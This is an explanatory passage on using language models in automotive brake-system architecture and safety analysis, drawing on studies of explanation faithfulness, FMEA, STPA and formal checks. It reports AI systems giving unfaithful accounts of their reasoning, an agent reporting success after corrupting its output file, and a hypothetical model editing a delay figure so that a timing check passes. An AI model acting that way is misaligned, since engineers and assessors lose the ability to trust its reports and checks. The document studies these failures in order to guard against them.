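Suppose the engineer asks the model why the comparator waits for three mismatches, and it answers that this filters out electrical noise. The answer is plausible, but the model may have written "three" because many published designs use that number. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what led to the output.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the explanations models give often don't reflect how the models reached their answers. In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to a question, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind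 of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no comparable figures are known for the leading models of late 2026. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with suggested answers can make explanations look less faithful than they are. Still, the problem is not limited to one generation of models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to how it produced that answer. The explanation can also differ from one run to the next.

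A decision record needs to explain why alternatives were rejected, and Rastogi (2026) tested explanations of this kind in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models chose between several candidates and named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added that fact to the profile and asked again. In one of three test designs, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The same comparison showed no significant effect in the other two designs. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Larger models probably make fewer such errors, but a brake engineer should still check a statement such as "rejected because the processor has no spare core" against the hardware list.

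*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) suggests changing one detail of the input and checking whether the decision changes and, if so, whether the explanation mentions that detail. An engineer can run a similar test on a design. For the comparator, the engineer could say in the prompt that the signal has no noise. If the model still proposes three mismatches, noise probably did not determine the number. The engineer would have to repeat the test several times because designs vary between runs.

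An explanation can faithfully report why a model made a design choice without justifying that choice. "Three is the usual number" might be faithful, but it would be a poor reason for a braking system. The assessor needs a reason that is true and sufficient for this product, even if it was thought of afterwards. Human designers also give reasons after the fact, and assessors do not reject sound designs because of it. An unfaithful explanation does most harm when engineers treat it as evidence of analysis, for example by accepting the model's statement that it considered a clock failure.

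An engineer therefore has to adopt each reason and be able to defend it without referring back to the model. A useful way to do this, proposed by Murphy and colleagues (2026) in *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)*, is to divide an agent's rationale into separate claims that a tool or a person can check. The noise explanation for the comparator contains three such claims. The first is that noise can cause single mismatches, which the engineer can measure. The second is that bursts end before the last sample, which the engineer can check with the same measurement. The third is that the comparator still reacts in time, which the engineer can check by addition and which is false for the model's original choice.

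Adopting a reason also takes attention, which frequent approval requests wear down. Van Heesch and colleagues compare engineers who approve one AI proposal after another to people who dismiss cookie banners without reading them. Signing this way would complete the decision record even though no one had examined the reason.

### The provenance record

While a decision record contains the reason an engineer has adopted, a provenance record shows how that piece of the design came about. Seres, who wants developers to trace everything a model generates, adds that the project's assurance plan should list the model as a tool. Ji likewise proposes that engineers mark AI contributions, give each a status such as proposed or confirmed, and have a named person accept it before it enters the official record. For the comparator, a completed record might look like this (all details are invented):

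| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Hosted general-purpose model, version string 4.1-0914 as returned by the provider, used on 3 November 2026 |
| Inputs | Brake requirements issue 7, hardware list issue 3, prompt file P-12 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.5, no timing analyser connected, second of three runs |
| Output | File ARCH-02, unedited: sample every 10 ms, report a fault after three mismatches |
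| Edits | 12 November: M. Okafor changed the interval to 5 ms and the count to four after the safety review |
| Reviewer | M. Okafor, software architect, adopted the reason in decision record 14. L. Brandt, safety engineer, reviewed the derived requirement |
| Status | Accepted with changes, subject to measurement of noise bursts |

Several of these entries would help an investigator. The settings show that the model had no proper tool for calculating the timing. The input field shows which issue of the requirements the model received, so a reviewer can tell whether it had the current limits. The choice of the second of three runs is also worth recording because it is a design decision. If one of the discarded designs had separate clocks, a reviewer would want to know why the engineer rejected it.

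The record needs to cover individual decisions as well as whole files. If the team labels the entire architecture "AI-generated, reviewed", nobody can later tell which numbers an engineer checked and which were left over from the first draft.

### When nobody can reproduce the output

An engineer who sends the same prompt a year later may get a different design or find that the provider has withdrawn the model. Setting the model to always choose the most probable token can make its output more repeatable. In Rastogi's experiment, models with this setting repeated their original choice in all 1,264 control cases. But he ran these open models himself, within a single series of tests. A company that uses a hosted model cannot keep the hardware or supporting software unchanged.

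This matters less if the team treats the generated architecture as a source document. A project has to be able to rebuild its executable program from the source code, because the program in the car must match the code the engineers verified. Nobody expects an architect to recreate a drawing by thinking through the problem again. The team keeps the drawing under configuration control, and it can do the same with a generated design. It should not regenerate the architecture automatically during software builds, because the design in the product could then differ from the one the engineers reviewed.

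The team should keep the exact prompt, every file it supplied, the unedited output and the results of any tools the model called, along with a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal later changes. It can also keep the model's written reasoning, provided it labels this as generated text and not as the design rationale. A reviewer can then compare the unedited output with the accepted version to see what people changed.

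These records matter most when someone discovers a fault in the tool. Suppose the company finds that one version of the model often gives redundant channels the same clock. It can search the provenance records for every design that version contributed to and examine those first. Without the records, it would have to inspect every recent design. Reproducing the model's original output would not help much with this search.

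### Following a change through the links

Change impact analysis identifies what a proposed change affects and which evidence engineers must produce again. NASA lists this analysis among the uses of traceability data, which show the affected areas and the people to notify. The analyst follows the changed element's links in both directions and reopens any claim that relied on something that has changed.

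Suppose the brake team asks the model for a new version of the architecture that supports a different pedal sensor. The new design supports the sensor, but it also moves the comparator from its own processor core onto the core that runs channel A. The requirement is the same, and the comparator and all its connections are still in place, so a tool that looks only for missing links would not detect the move.

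The team can detect the move if it recorded the original placement as a derived requirement, such as "the comparator shall run on a core that runs neither channel". That requirement now has no design element that meets it. Following its links leads to these claims:

| Claim to reopen | Why the move affects it | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The comparator detects a failure of channel A | A fault that stops the core stops both | Safety analysis, and a test that halts the core |
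| The brakes reach a safe condition within 50 ms | The comparator may have to wait for channel A | Timing and schedule analysis, fault-injection tests |
| The controller responds to the pedal within 100 ms | The comparator takes processor time from channel A | Timing analysis for channel A |
| Channel A cannot corrupt the comparator's data | The two programs now share a core | Evidence of freedom from interference |
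| The team checked the architecture for shared resources | The core is a new shared resource | The search, and the tool classification that relied on it |

The analyst cannot stop after the first claim that passes, because a design can meet its timing limit and still fail to report a fault. With sampling every 5 milliseconds and four mismatches, the longest total time was 45 milliseconds. If channel A can keep the core for up to 4 milliseconds before the comparator runs, the total rises to 49 milliseconds, which is still within the limit. However, if channel A's software gets stuck in a loop and nothing takes the core away from it, the comparator never runs and cannot report that channel A has failed. The timing analysis does not cover this case because it assumes that channel A eventually gives up the core.

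Other evidence can still apply. The noise measurements remain valid if the new sensor has similar noise, which someone has to confirm. Tests of the force calculation remain valid if that code has not changed. An impact analysis should state why each piece of evidence remains valid, since a reviewer cannot otherwise tell whether it was kept deliberately or by oversight.

### Regenerating the design or changing part of it

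The comparator moved because the team asked for a whole new architecture when it needed only a new sensor interface. The team could have given the model the accepted design, listed the elements that could change, and rejected any other change. With a text notation such as SysML v2 or AADL, a program can compare the two versions and list every difference, including a changed processor core if the notation represents cores.

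Limiting a change to one component can greatly reduce the analysis that has to be repeated. In a design with 16 components, any one component belongs to only 15 of the 120 pairs. The other 105 need new analysis only where a shared resource connects them to the changed component. If the model regenerates the whole design, the team has to start by assuming that all 120 pairs may have changed. The model may also rename or merge components, which breaks the links to them, and a person then has to work out which new component corresponds to which old one.

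Regeneration can also lose decisions that nobody stated clearly. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote an existing business system and kept explicit rules, such as validations in the code, but dropped several that depended on optional parameters or on thresholds inside database queries. A brake design contains similar rules. If the only trace of the noise problem is a comparator setting of four, a model that starts again from the requirements has no basis for choosing four.

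A model may not stay within the limits set for a change. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of tests that coding agents passed fell by an average of 27 points as the tasks added structural constraints, such as required layers. It also cites evidence that an architecture document helped a model write code that matched the intended design. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) found that the prompt's wording affected program structure in one architecture but not the other, while an AI reviewer shifted the structure of both. A team should therefore compare versions again after any automated review that can edit the design.

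*A-SAW* (2026) describes a workflow that suits limited changes. Agents read a version-controlled architecture repository and propose drafts, but they never commit to the main branch, and every draft must pass human review. For safety-related work, the proposal would also need to list the links it affects and the claims it reopens, so that the reviewer assesses the consequences as well as the change itself.

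There are still good reasons to regenerate a whole design. After many small changes, an architecture can become harder to analyse than a new one, and a major new requirement may not fit the old structure. Engineers can also compare new designs with the current one. If three new versions all give the comparator its own core and the current one does not, the engineer has reason to investigate why. But a team that adopts a regenerated architecture should treat it as a new design and reuse old evidence only where it can show that the evidence still applies.

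## Analysing how a generated design can fail

When the brake comparator moved onto channel A's core, the team had to ask again what happens if that core stops. Engineers answer such questions with failure analysis, a systematic study of how a design can fail and what follows. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* (Hammad, Moro and Taher, 2026) lists three analyses for software under ISO 26262: failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and dependent failure analysis. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

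| Method | Starting point | What engineers need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A failure of one component | The components, their functions and interfaces | A table of failures with their causes, effects and means of detection |
| Fault tree analysis | One dangerous event | The architecture, and failure rates if they want a probability | A tree of causes, and the smallest combinations that produce the event |
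| STPA | Losses that must not occur | A model of what controls what, and with what feedback | Unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and constraints on the design |
| Dependent failure analysis | Parts that should fail independently | Circuit diagrams, build files and the list of independence claims | Shared causes, and a measure against each |

### Component failures and fault trees

In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects on neighbouring components and then on the car. They usually score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and often multiply the three scores to rank the failures.

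The result depends on what counts as a component. If the clock in the brake design has its own row, the analyst will write that if it stops, both channels stop and the car loses its brakes. But a generated diagram might show the clock only as a label inside each channel. The analyst could then write "channel A loses its timing, channel B continues" in one row and the reverse in another, and both rows would look safe.

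A fault tree works in the other direction. As *JFTA-Bench* (2026) describes the method, engineers start from a failure of the whole system and use Boolean logic to break it down into basic events, such as a failed component. The 126 trees in that dataset average 140 nodes, but the brake example needs only a few. Its top event, in which neither channel commands any braking force, happens if the clock stops or if channels A and B fail independently. The clock is therefore a single point of failure, which the tree makes obvious as long as someone knows that the channels share it.

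The fault tree also depends on what the comparator does. If it switches off both channels whenever they disagree, a failure in either channel is enough to disable the brakes, so adding the second channel makes loss of braking more likely.

### Unsafe control without a failed part

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains the case for STPA. Fault trees and FMEA deal with broken components, while most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

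Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, set out its four steps. Engineers define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and then look for scenarios that could cause them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the comparator's command to disconnect both brake channels, they could be:

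| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | Channel A demands full braking by mistake and stays connected |
| The command itself is dangerous | The comparator disconnects both channels while the driver is pressing the pedal |
| The timing or order is wrong | The command comes too late to make the brakes safe within 50 milliseconds |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The channels stay disconnected after the disagreement has ended |

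The dangerous command in the second row is the flaw that could pass every architecture objective in DO-178C. STPA exposes it because the analyst has to consider the command in a driving situation, even if the comparator works perfectly.

The method takes a lot of work, which is one reason engineers want a language model to help. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

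### Two brake channels and one clock

Dependent failure analysis checks whether redundant components would fail independently. It covers cascades, in which one component's failure causes another's, and common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. The brake example shows how much a common cause can matter.

Suppose each channel fails at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and both work at the start of a trip lasting t = 10 hours. Each channel's probability of failing during the trip is about λt = 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, an average of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Part 5 of ISO 26262 gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal, so the design appears to meet the target by a factor of ten.

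Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as the clock. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The probability of losing both channels is then approximately

βλt + ((1 − β)λt)² = 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹

| Assumption | Both channels fail in a 10-hour trip | Average per hour | Compared with the ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | One tenth of it |
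| 5% of failures shared | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 times too high |

Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so better hardware inside each channel would hardly reduce it. To meet the target with these failure rates, β would have to be below about 0.09%, meaning that fewer than one failure in 1,100 could have a shared cause. The example assumes a β of 5%. In practice, engineers often estimate β from a checklist of how well they have separated the channels, so the estimate's accuracy is limited by their knowledge of what the channels share.

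The independent figure also assumes that someone notices a dead channel before the next trip. Without a common cause, the average rate of losing both channels is λ²t, which reaches 10⁻⁸ per hour when t is 100 hours. So a generated design with separate clocks but no regular test of each channel could still miss the target.

### Why the arithmetic does not cover the filter library

A clock oscillator can break at any time, and a manufacturer can estimate how often this happens across many of them. A defect in the signal-filter library is systematic. It is present in every car from the first day and takes effect whenever a certain input occurs, such as a pedal signal that changes unusually fast.

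Both channels read the same pedal and run the same filter, so an input that triggers the defect in one will usually trigger it in the other. Multiplying the channels' small failure probabilities would be wrong, because the second failure is almost certain once the first has happened. The formula also has no meaningful value for λ, since the failure frequency depends on how people drive and on a defect nobody has found yet.

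The comparator doesn't help either. If the clock stops, both channels go silent, which a monitor with its own clock can detect. If the filter is wrong, the comparator may receive the same wrong value from both channels and detect no difference. To deal with this risk, engineers can develop the library to full ASIL D, use two different filters, or add a check based on another principle, such as comparing the commanded force with how quickly the car is slowing.

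### Splitting an ASIL D requirement between two channels

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows developers to split a requirement between redundant elements with lower grades. They can divide ASIL D into C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management, with no ASIL). They write the original grade in brackets, so each brake channel might be labelled "ASIL B(D)".

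Each channel must meet the original safety requirement by itself, so channel A has to slow the car adequately when channel B is not working. The channels must also be sufficiently independent. This is stricter than freedom from interference because it rules out common-cause failures as well as cascading ones. The hardware target stays at 10⁻⁸ per hour, and developers must still integrate the two channels according to the rules for ASIL D.

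The generated brake design does not meet these conditions because its channels share a clock and use copies of the same filter, which do not count as independent. The team could give each channel its own clock and a separately developed ASIL B filter. Or it could keep one filter and develop it to ASIL D, but then the split saves money only on the remaining software. A comparator that can disconnect both channels also needs ASIL D, since its failure alone could remove all braking.

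When a language model writes "ASIL B(D)" on a diagram, someone still has to prove that the label is correct. The dependent failure analysis should also cover the model, since it may have made the same mistake in both channels.

### Experiments with FMEA

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave general-purpose models diagrams of several automotive systems, had them fill in complete FMEA sheets, and compared the results with answers validated by functional safety experts. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70% to 90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detection. The models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure, and badly drawn diagrams made their results much worse.

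A model with 92% accuracy could still make a serious omission. The human designs that Li and colleagues collected averaged 16 components and 12 connections, so such a model would get about two of the 28 wrong. If it missed the clock, the FMEA would have no row for the clock, though its other rows could still be correct.

Hammad and colleagues tested whether a language model can identify which parts of a system depend on each other. They used AUTOSAR, a standard set of basic software modules for car controllers, and chose 15 modules with 95 documented dependencies. A small Qwen3 model using only its training missed 62 of the 95, and 73% of the dependencies it listed did not exist. They then built a tool that retrieves the specification of each module and rejects any dependency without evidence in the text. The tool found all 95 dependencies and listed no false ones.

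That perfect score is less reassuring than it looks because the list of correct answers came from the same kind of documents that the tool searches, and two dependencies needed rules that Hammad and colleagues had added. Three safety engineers found the drafts useful but noticed that they missed undocumented dependencies, such as shared memory regions and interactions between interrupts. Hammad and colleagues accept such omissions because they consider false alarms worse. In a dependent failure analysis, omissions are more likely to be the worse error, because a missed dependency can leave both brake channels on the same clock, while an invented one wastes a few hours of review.

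### Experiments with STPA

The earliest tests are now mostly of historical interest. MIT PSAS's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) reports that ChatGPT appeared to ignore guidance in the STPA Handbook and, in every iteration, missed satellite hazards that human analysts had found. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, by Qi, Zhao and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT's results were more conservative and less comprehensive than the human analyses used for comparison. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work unaided, and neither built properly on its earlier answers. This is a serious weakness in a method where each step depends on the one before.

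Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o more input: the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, all from the STPA Handbook. Annotators familiar with the method judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions it generated correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They also judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

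The second result overstates the model's performance. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios concerned those hazards. For example, the analysis of aircraft brakes included a satellite communication error that prevents scientific data collection. Without these 22, only 28 scenarios remain, of which 27 were judged correct and useful. The experiment also did not measure how many hazards the model missed, and the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

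Tetteh and colleagues tried to prevent omissions by giving part of the work to a conventional program. In their tool, the model proposes the controllers and their actions, and the program then creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. They ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.

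A fourfold difference in the number of entries means that the choice of model largely determined how detailed the analysis was. More entries are not necessarily better, and Tetteh and colleagues did not check these lists against an expert's. The slots cannot prevent this variation between models, because a controller that the model never proposes gets no slots. Repeating the analysis with the same model would not reveal the variation, since the number of entries usually changed little between runs. One model returned eight truncated answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". An engineer could easily mistake such an entry for a judgement that the action is safe.

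### Grading the risk

An analysis can identify the right hazard and still assign it the wrong grade. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFARI* with 1,000 of the 3,000 cases they had collected from industrial car projects. All the cases concern a car producing drive force the driver did not request. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, received a driving situation and had to describe the hazard and rate severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. Certified safety engineers produced the reference answers.

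The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for reproducing the chain of events was 0.200 out of 1, because the models left out details such as road curvature or poor grip. The scoring may have been harsh, since in one published example the engineers' answer includes a downhill road that is not in the printed scenario.

The ASIL ratings were poor. The best macro-F1, which gives rare and common ratings equal weight, was 0.261. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a model correctly rated severity and exposure but did not account for the 33 metres the driver had to react, so it assigned ASIL D instead of B. That error would raise development costs without making the system less safe.

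The models also often erred in the other direction. They rated 14.9% of the ASIL A to C cases as needing no ASIL, and this rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first. If a team accepted such a rating for its brakes, it would develop the whole architecture under the wrong rules, and even a flawless FMEA afterwards would not correct that. Newer models may do better, but on this evidence engineers should assign the integrity level themselves.

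### When one model designs and analyses

Marini and Krus cite earlier work that used language models to help with architecture, and other work that used them to help with FMEA or STPA. A team could easily use one model for both tasks, but it would then lose much of the benefit of a separate analysis.

A model analysing its own design would probably take the list of components from its own description, so anything it left out of the design would also be missing from the analysis. If the brake design assumes that the shared clock never fails, the model generates the FMEA from text that contains that assumption. In a new conversation, the model no longer has that text, but its training is the same, so it may still overlook the shared clock for the same reason it proposed it.

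The beta-factor reasoning also applies here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of generated designs contain a dangerous shared resource and the analysis misses 20% of these. If the two errors are independent, 2% of designs keep the flaw. If half of the flaws come from a blind spot that affects both design and analysis, the analysis misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest. In that case, 6% of designs keep the flaw. No known experiment has measured how often a model misses the dangers in its own architecture, or compared this with how often it misses them in someone else's. Using a different model for the analysis should help, although two models can make the same errors.

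There is also evidence that AI analysis finds things people miss. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o check which hazards in the STPA Handbook could lead to which losses. It identified that needlessly exposing a nonpatient to radiation could lead to physical injury to "a patient or nonpatient", a link the experts who wrote the handbook had left out. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) says language models can help by suggesting new failure knowledge, but it also reports inconsistent risk scores. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), product safety professionals rated ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. It was better at brainstorming failures than at other tasks, but some of its advice was generic or outlandish.

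This evidence is encouraging but limited. The link in the handbook was a missing cross-reference between a known hazard and a known loss, and findings from consumer products may not apply to brake controllers. Still, engineers also overlook things, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest that a model may help them counter the tendency to look for confirmation that a design works. A wrong suggestion does little harm if an engineer reads and rejects it.

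The case for adding AI analysis to human analysis is therefore much stronger than the case for replacing human analysis. AI analysis is also fast and cheap. Hammad and colleagues report about 15 seconds and just over one cent for an FMEA of three modules, compared with an estimated four to eight hours of an engineer's time for a single pair. A team could repeat the analysis every time the architecture changes. Most of the remaining work is checking the output, since 183 unsafe control actions at five minutes each would take about 15 hours.

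The analysis is easier to check if the engineers set its structure. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that answers to a single request for hazards are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. For the brakes, the engineers could draw the control structure themselves and list every shared resource from the circuit diagrams and build files. The model would then suggest failures and scenarios for each item, and the engineers would add their own. The clock would have a row in the FMEA even if the model flagged no problem with sharing it.

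## Automatic checks and AI reviewers

A conventional program can find some design flaws without engineering judgement if the architecture is written in a formal modelling language. In AADL and SysML v2, each component, port and connection is a separate element with a defined meaning, so the program can check the design by fixed rules. The same design always produces the same result, and the check takes little enough computing to run after every change. However, the program can check only what someone has written into the design.

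### What a program can check

A parser rejects text that breaks the rules of the notation, and a validator then checks that every name refers to an existing element of a suitable type. Further checks compare the two ends of each connection, add up delays, or compare what one component needs with what the others provide. The table shows these checks applied to the brake example.

| Check | A flaw it would catch | A flaw that would pass |
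|---|---|---|
| Syntax and names | A connection leads to a component that does not exist | The comparator is missing, along with all its connections |
| Interface types | Channel A sends newtons, and the comparator expects a percentage | Both ports specify newtons, but the code sends kilonewtons |
| Connection rules | Both channels drive one motor input, and nothing chooses between them | The channels have separate connections but share a clock |
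| Timing | The stages take longer than 100 ms in total | The figure for one stage is wrong |
| Contracts | A component needs exclusive use of a resource that others also use | A component has a need that nobody wrote down |

Most tools have only the syntax and name checks built in. For the other checks, engineers have to add types, delays or rules to the design. LaVoie and colleagues ran a repair loop until a SysML v2 checker reported no errors, but they state that passing the checker does not guarantee an adequate architecture.

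Checks can also cover how the system behaves over time. In *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models*, Marley and Ji (2026) built a process that runs test cases from a SysML model on specialists' models of parts of the system, then returns the results to the SysML model. It can check the order and timing of events, as well as responses that depend on the system's state. Marley and Ji argue that earlier work of this kind concentrated on performance figures and neglected behaviour and interfaces.

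### Contracts and the 100-millisecond limit

A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies. As Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) point out in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, a SysML v2 requirement already has this form. If all its assumed constraints hold, all its required constraints must hold too. The AGREE tool checks whether the component contracts in an AADL model together satisfy the contract of the whole system.

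The brake controller must respond to the pedal within 100 milliseconds. Suppose the design contains these contracts, with worst-case times:

| Stage | Assumes | Guarantees completion within |
|---|---|---|
| Read and filter the pedal signal | The sensor has power | 15 ms |
| Calculate the braking force | No other program uses the channel's core | 40 ms |
| Send the command over the bus, a cable that several devices share | Nothing stated | 20 ms |
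| Start the brake motor | The command arrives undamaged | 15 ms |

The total is 15 + 40 + 20 + 15 = 90 milliseconds, so the design passes, 10 milliseconds under the limit. An engineer then asks the language model to let a workshop computer read the brake data. The model routes the brake commands through a gateway that takes up to 20 milliseconds. The new total is 110 milliseconds, and the check rejects the design even if no reviewer has noticed the gateway.

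If the model then receives the error message and tries again, it could change the gateway's delay to 10 milliseconds. The total would be exactly 100, and the check would pass. The team should therefore keep delays that come from measurement or analysis in a file that the model cannot edit.

The original design could also be wrong. Suppose the bus takes 20 milliseconds only when no other device is sending, and diagnostic messages can delay a brake command by another 15. The bus stage then takes up to 35 milliseconds and the whole response up to 105, but the check still uses the stated 20 milliseconds for the bus, gets a total of 90 and passes the design.

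A contract can expose this mistake only if it states the assumption and the design lists every device on the bus. Suppose the bus's contract guarantees delivery within 20 milliseconds when no other device is sending. A contract checker tests whether the design ensures this condition, and it reports a failure because the diagnostic component uses the same bus. The engineers can then reserve a time slot for brake commands or replace the 20 milliseconds with a figure that includes waiting time.

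Damera and colleagues measured how much such assumptions can matter. They simulated a warehouse robot that had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. They kept every component fixed except the controller that set the robot's speed and turning rate. The component that located people assumed the robot would turn slowly, because its camera image and laser scan lined up only when the robot did.

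Damera and colleagues then tested 384 candidate designs for the controller against two versions of its requirement. Only 12 designs met the version that included the neighbouring components' assumptions, and all 12 kept the worker safe even with the neighbours at the limits of their contracts. When the requirement stated only the robot's mission, 112 designs met it, but 88 of them violated the system's requirement at those limits.

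Ordinary testing did not reveal the difference. One of the 88 designs kept its distance from the worker in all 30 standard scenarios, but came within 0.14 metres when the neighbouring components operated at the edge of their contracts. Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

The experiment covered one simulated robot and a fairly small language model. The model never wrote a controller that passed, so it had to choose from the 384 designs. It also chose a safe design when it received the neighbours' limits in plain English. One choice is weak evidence, but it suggests that writing the assumptions down may matter more than the notation. Before the main tests, Damera and colleagues checked the fixed components against their contracts and had to change four limits and repair one component. A brake team should expect to correct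 some of its own figures after a similar check.

### From changed requirements to a checked design

In February 2026, researchers at the University of Oldenburg and the car supplier DENSO described a process that uses such checks when a customer changes the requirements. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, found that a single request to do everything led the model to miss changes and ignore instructions. Larger models had these problems less often but still had them. They therefore divided the work into small steps:

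1. For each section of the new requirements document, a language model finds the matching sections in the old one and lists the changes, quoting both versions as evidence.
2. The model proposes a small SysML v2 update for one changed requirement at a time.
3. Conventional software recompiles the design and runs static analysis, which examines the design without executing it. One rule flags two output ports that drive the same input port.
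4. The software saves each version that passes. If a later version fails, it returns to the last saved one and reports the failure.
5. The process generates tests and formal constraints, and ties each variable in them to a port, state or attribute in the design.

Cheng and colleagues measured only the matching of sections in step 1. They used versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing development processes, because the company's own documents are confidential. The combined answers of three models included 79% of the matching sections. A conventional comparison of wording then removed unlikely matches, which raised the share of proposed matches that were correct to 87% but also removed a few real ones. Missing about a fifth of the matches is serious because, if the process fails to match a changed brake requirement with its old version, it may treat the requirement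 as new and leave the component that met the old version unexamined.

For the architecture updates, the paper gives only a simplified example of automatic emergency braking and reports no success rate. It also describes a recurring failure in which the model replaced "::" with "." while writing the final file, after the agent had reported success and intermediate checks had passed. The design then no longer compiled. Returning to the saved version avoids a broken file, but that version may lack the latest requirement. A team that overlooked the failure report could continue with an outdated design that had passed every check.

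Engineers still have to write the rules for static analysis and give the final safety approval. Cheng and colleagues report that parts of the process are already in industrial use and have shortened the review of requirement changes. This evidence supports using the process to find and organise changes, but it does not show that the resulting architectures are safe.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of property

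A contract check is a simple form of formal verification, in which a program confirms mathematically that a design or code meets a formal specification. Language models can now write many of the specifications and proofs that used to take specialists a long time. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that a checked proof shows correctness only relative to the formal contract and its assumptions.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from Python projects, each with a formal specification that they had checked in several ways. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model the correct specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none.

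Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed their audit. They also report that 51% of the specifications from solved problems and 92% of those from unsolved problems failed, which would mean that fewer than half passed overall. The figures evidently cover different sets or contain an error, but either way many specifications were inadequate, usually because they constrained only part of the required behaviour.

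In tests on 1,403 C programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that incorrect code could pass verification because the language model had written a specification that was too weak or that repeated the code's mistake. Better prompts did not fully solve the problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that translations from ordinary language into formal notation usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance.

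In the brake example, a correct proof can be useless or even misleading. Suppose a language model translates the fault-handling requirement as "if the comparator reports a fault, the brakes reach a safe condition within 50 milliseconds". A comparator that never reports a fault satisfies this statement. The engineer could start the sentence with "if either channel fails" instead, but the formal version also has to define a safe condition. If the definition is "neither channel commands any braking force", the proof shows that the car loses its brakes within 50 milliseconds of a channel failure.

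Better proof tools cannot correct this, because a proof shows only that the design meets the definition. Validation means deciding whether the definition is right, and that depends on the hazard. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee can link a specification to what people intended in ordinary language. Making proofs quicker to produce still helps, because engineers can spend the time they save on the definition.

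Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately adding flaws to the design. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the original faulty code, and they made small changes to the corrected code to see whether verification then failed. A brake team could delete the comparator, connect both channels to one clock or add a gateway with a 20-millisecond delay. If a flawed version still passes, the specification does not cover that flaw. The test covers only the flaws the team tries, so the team should take them from its failure analysis.

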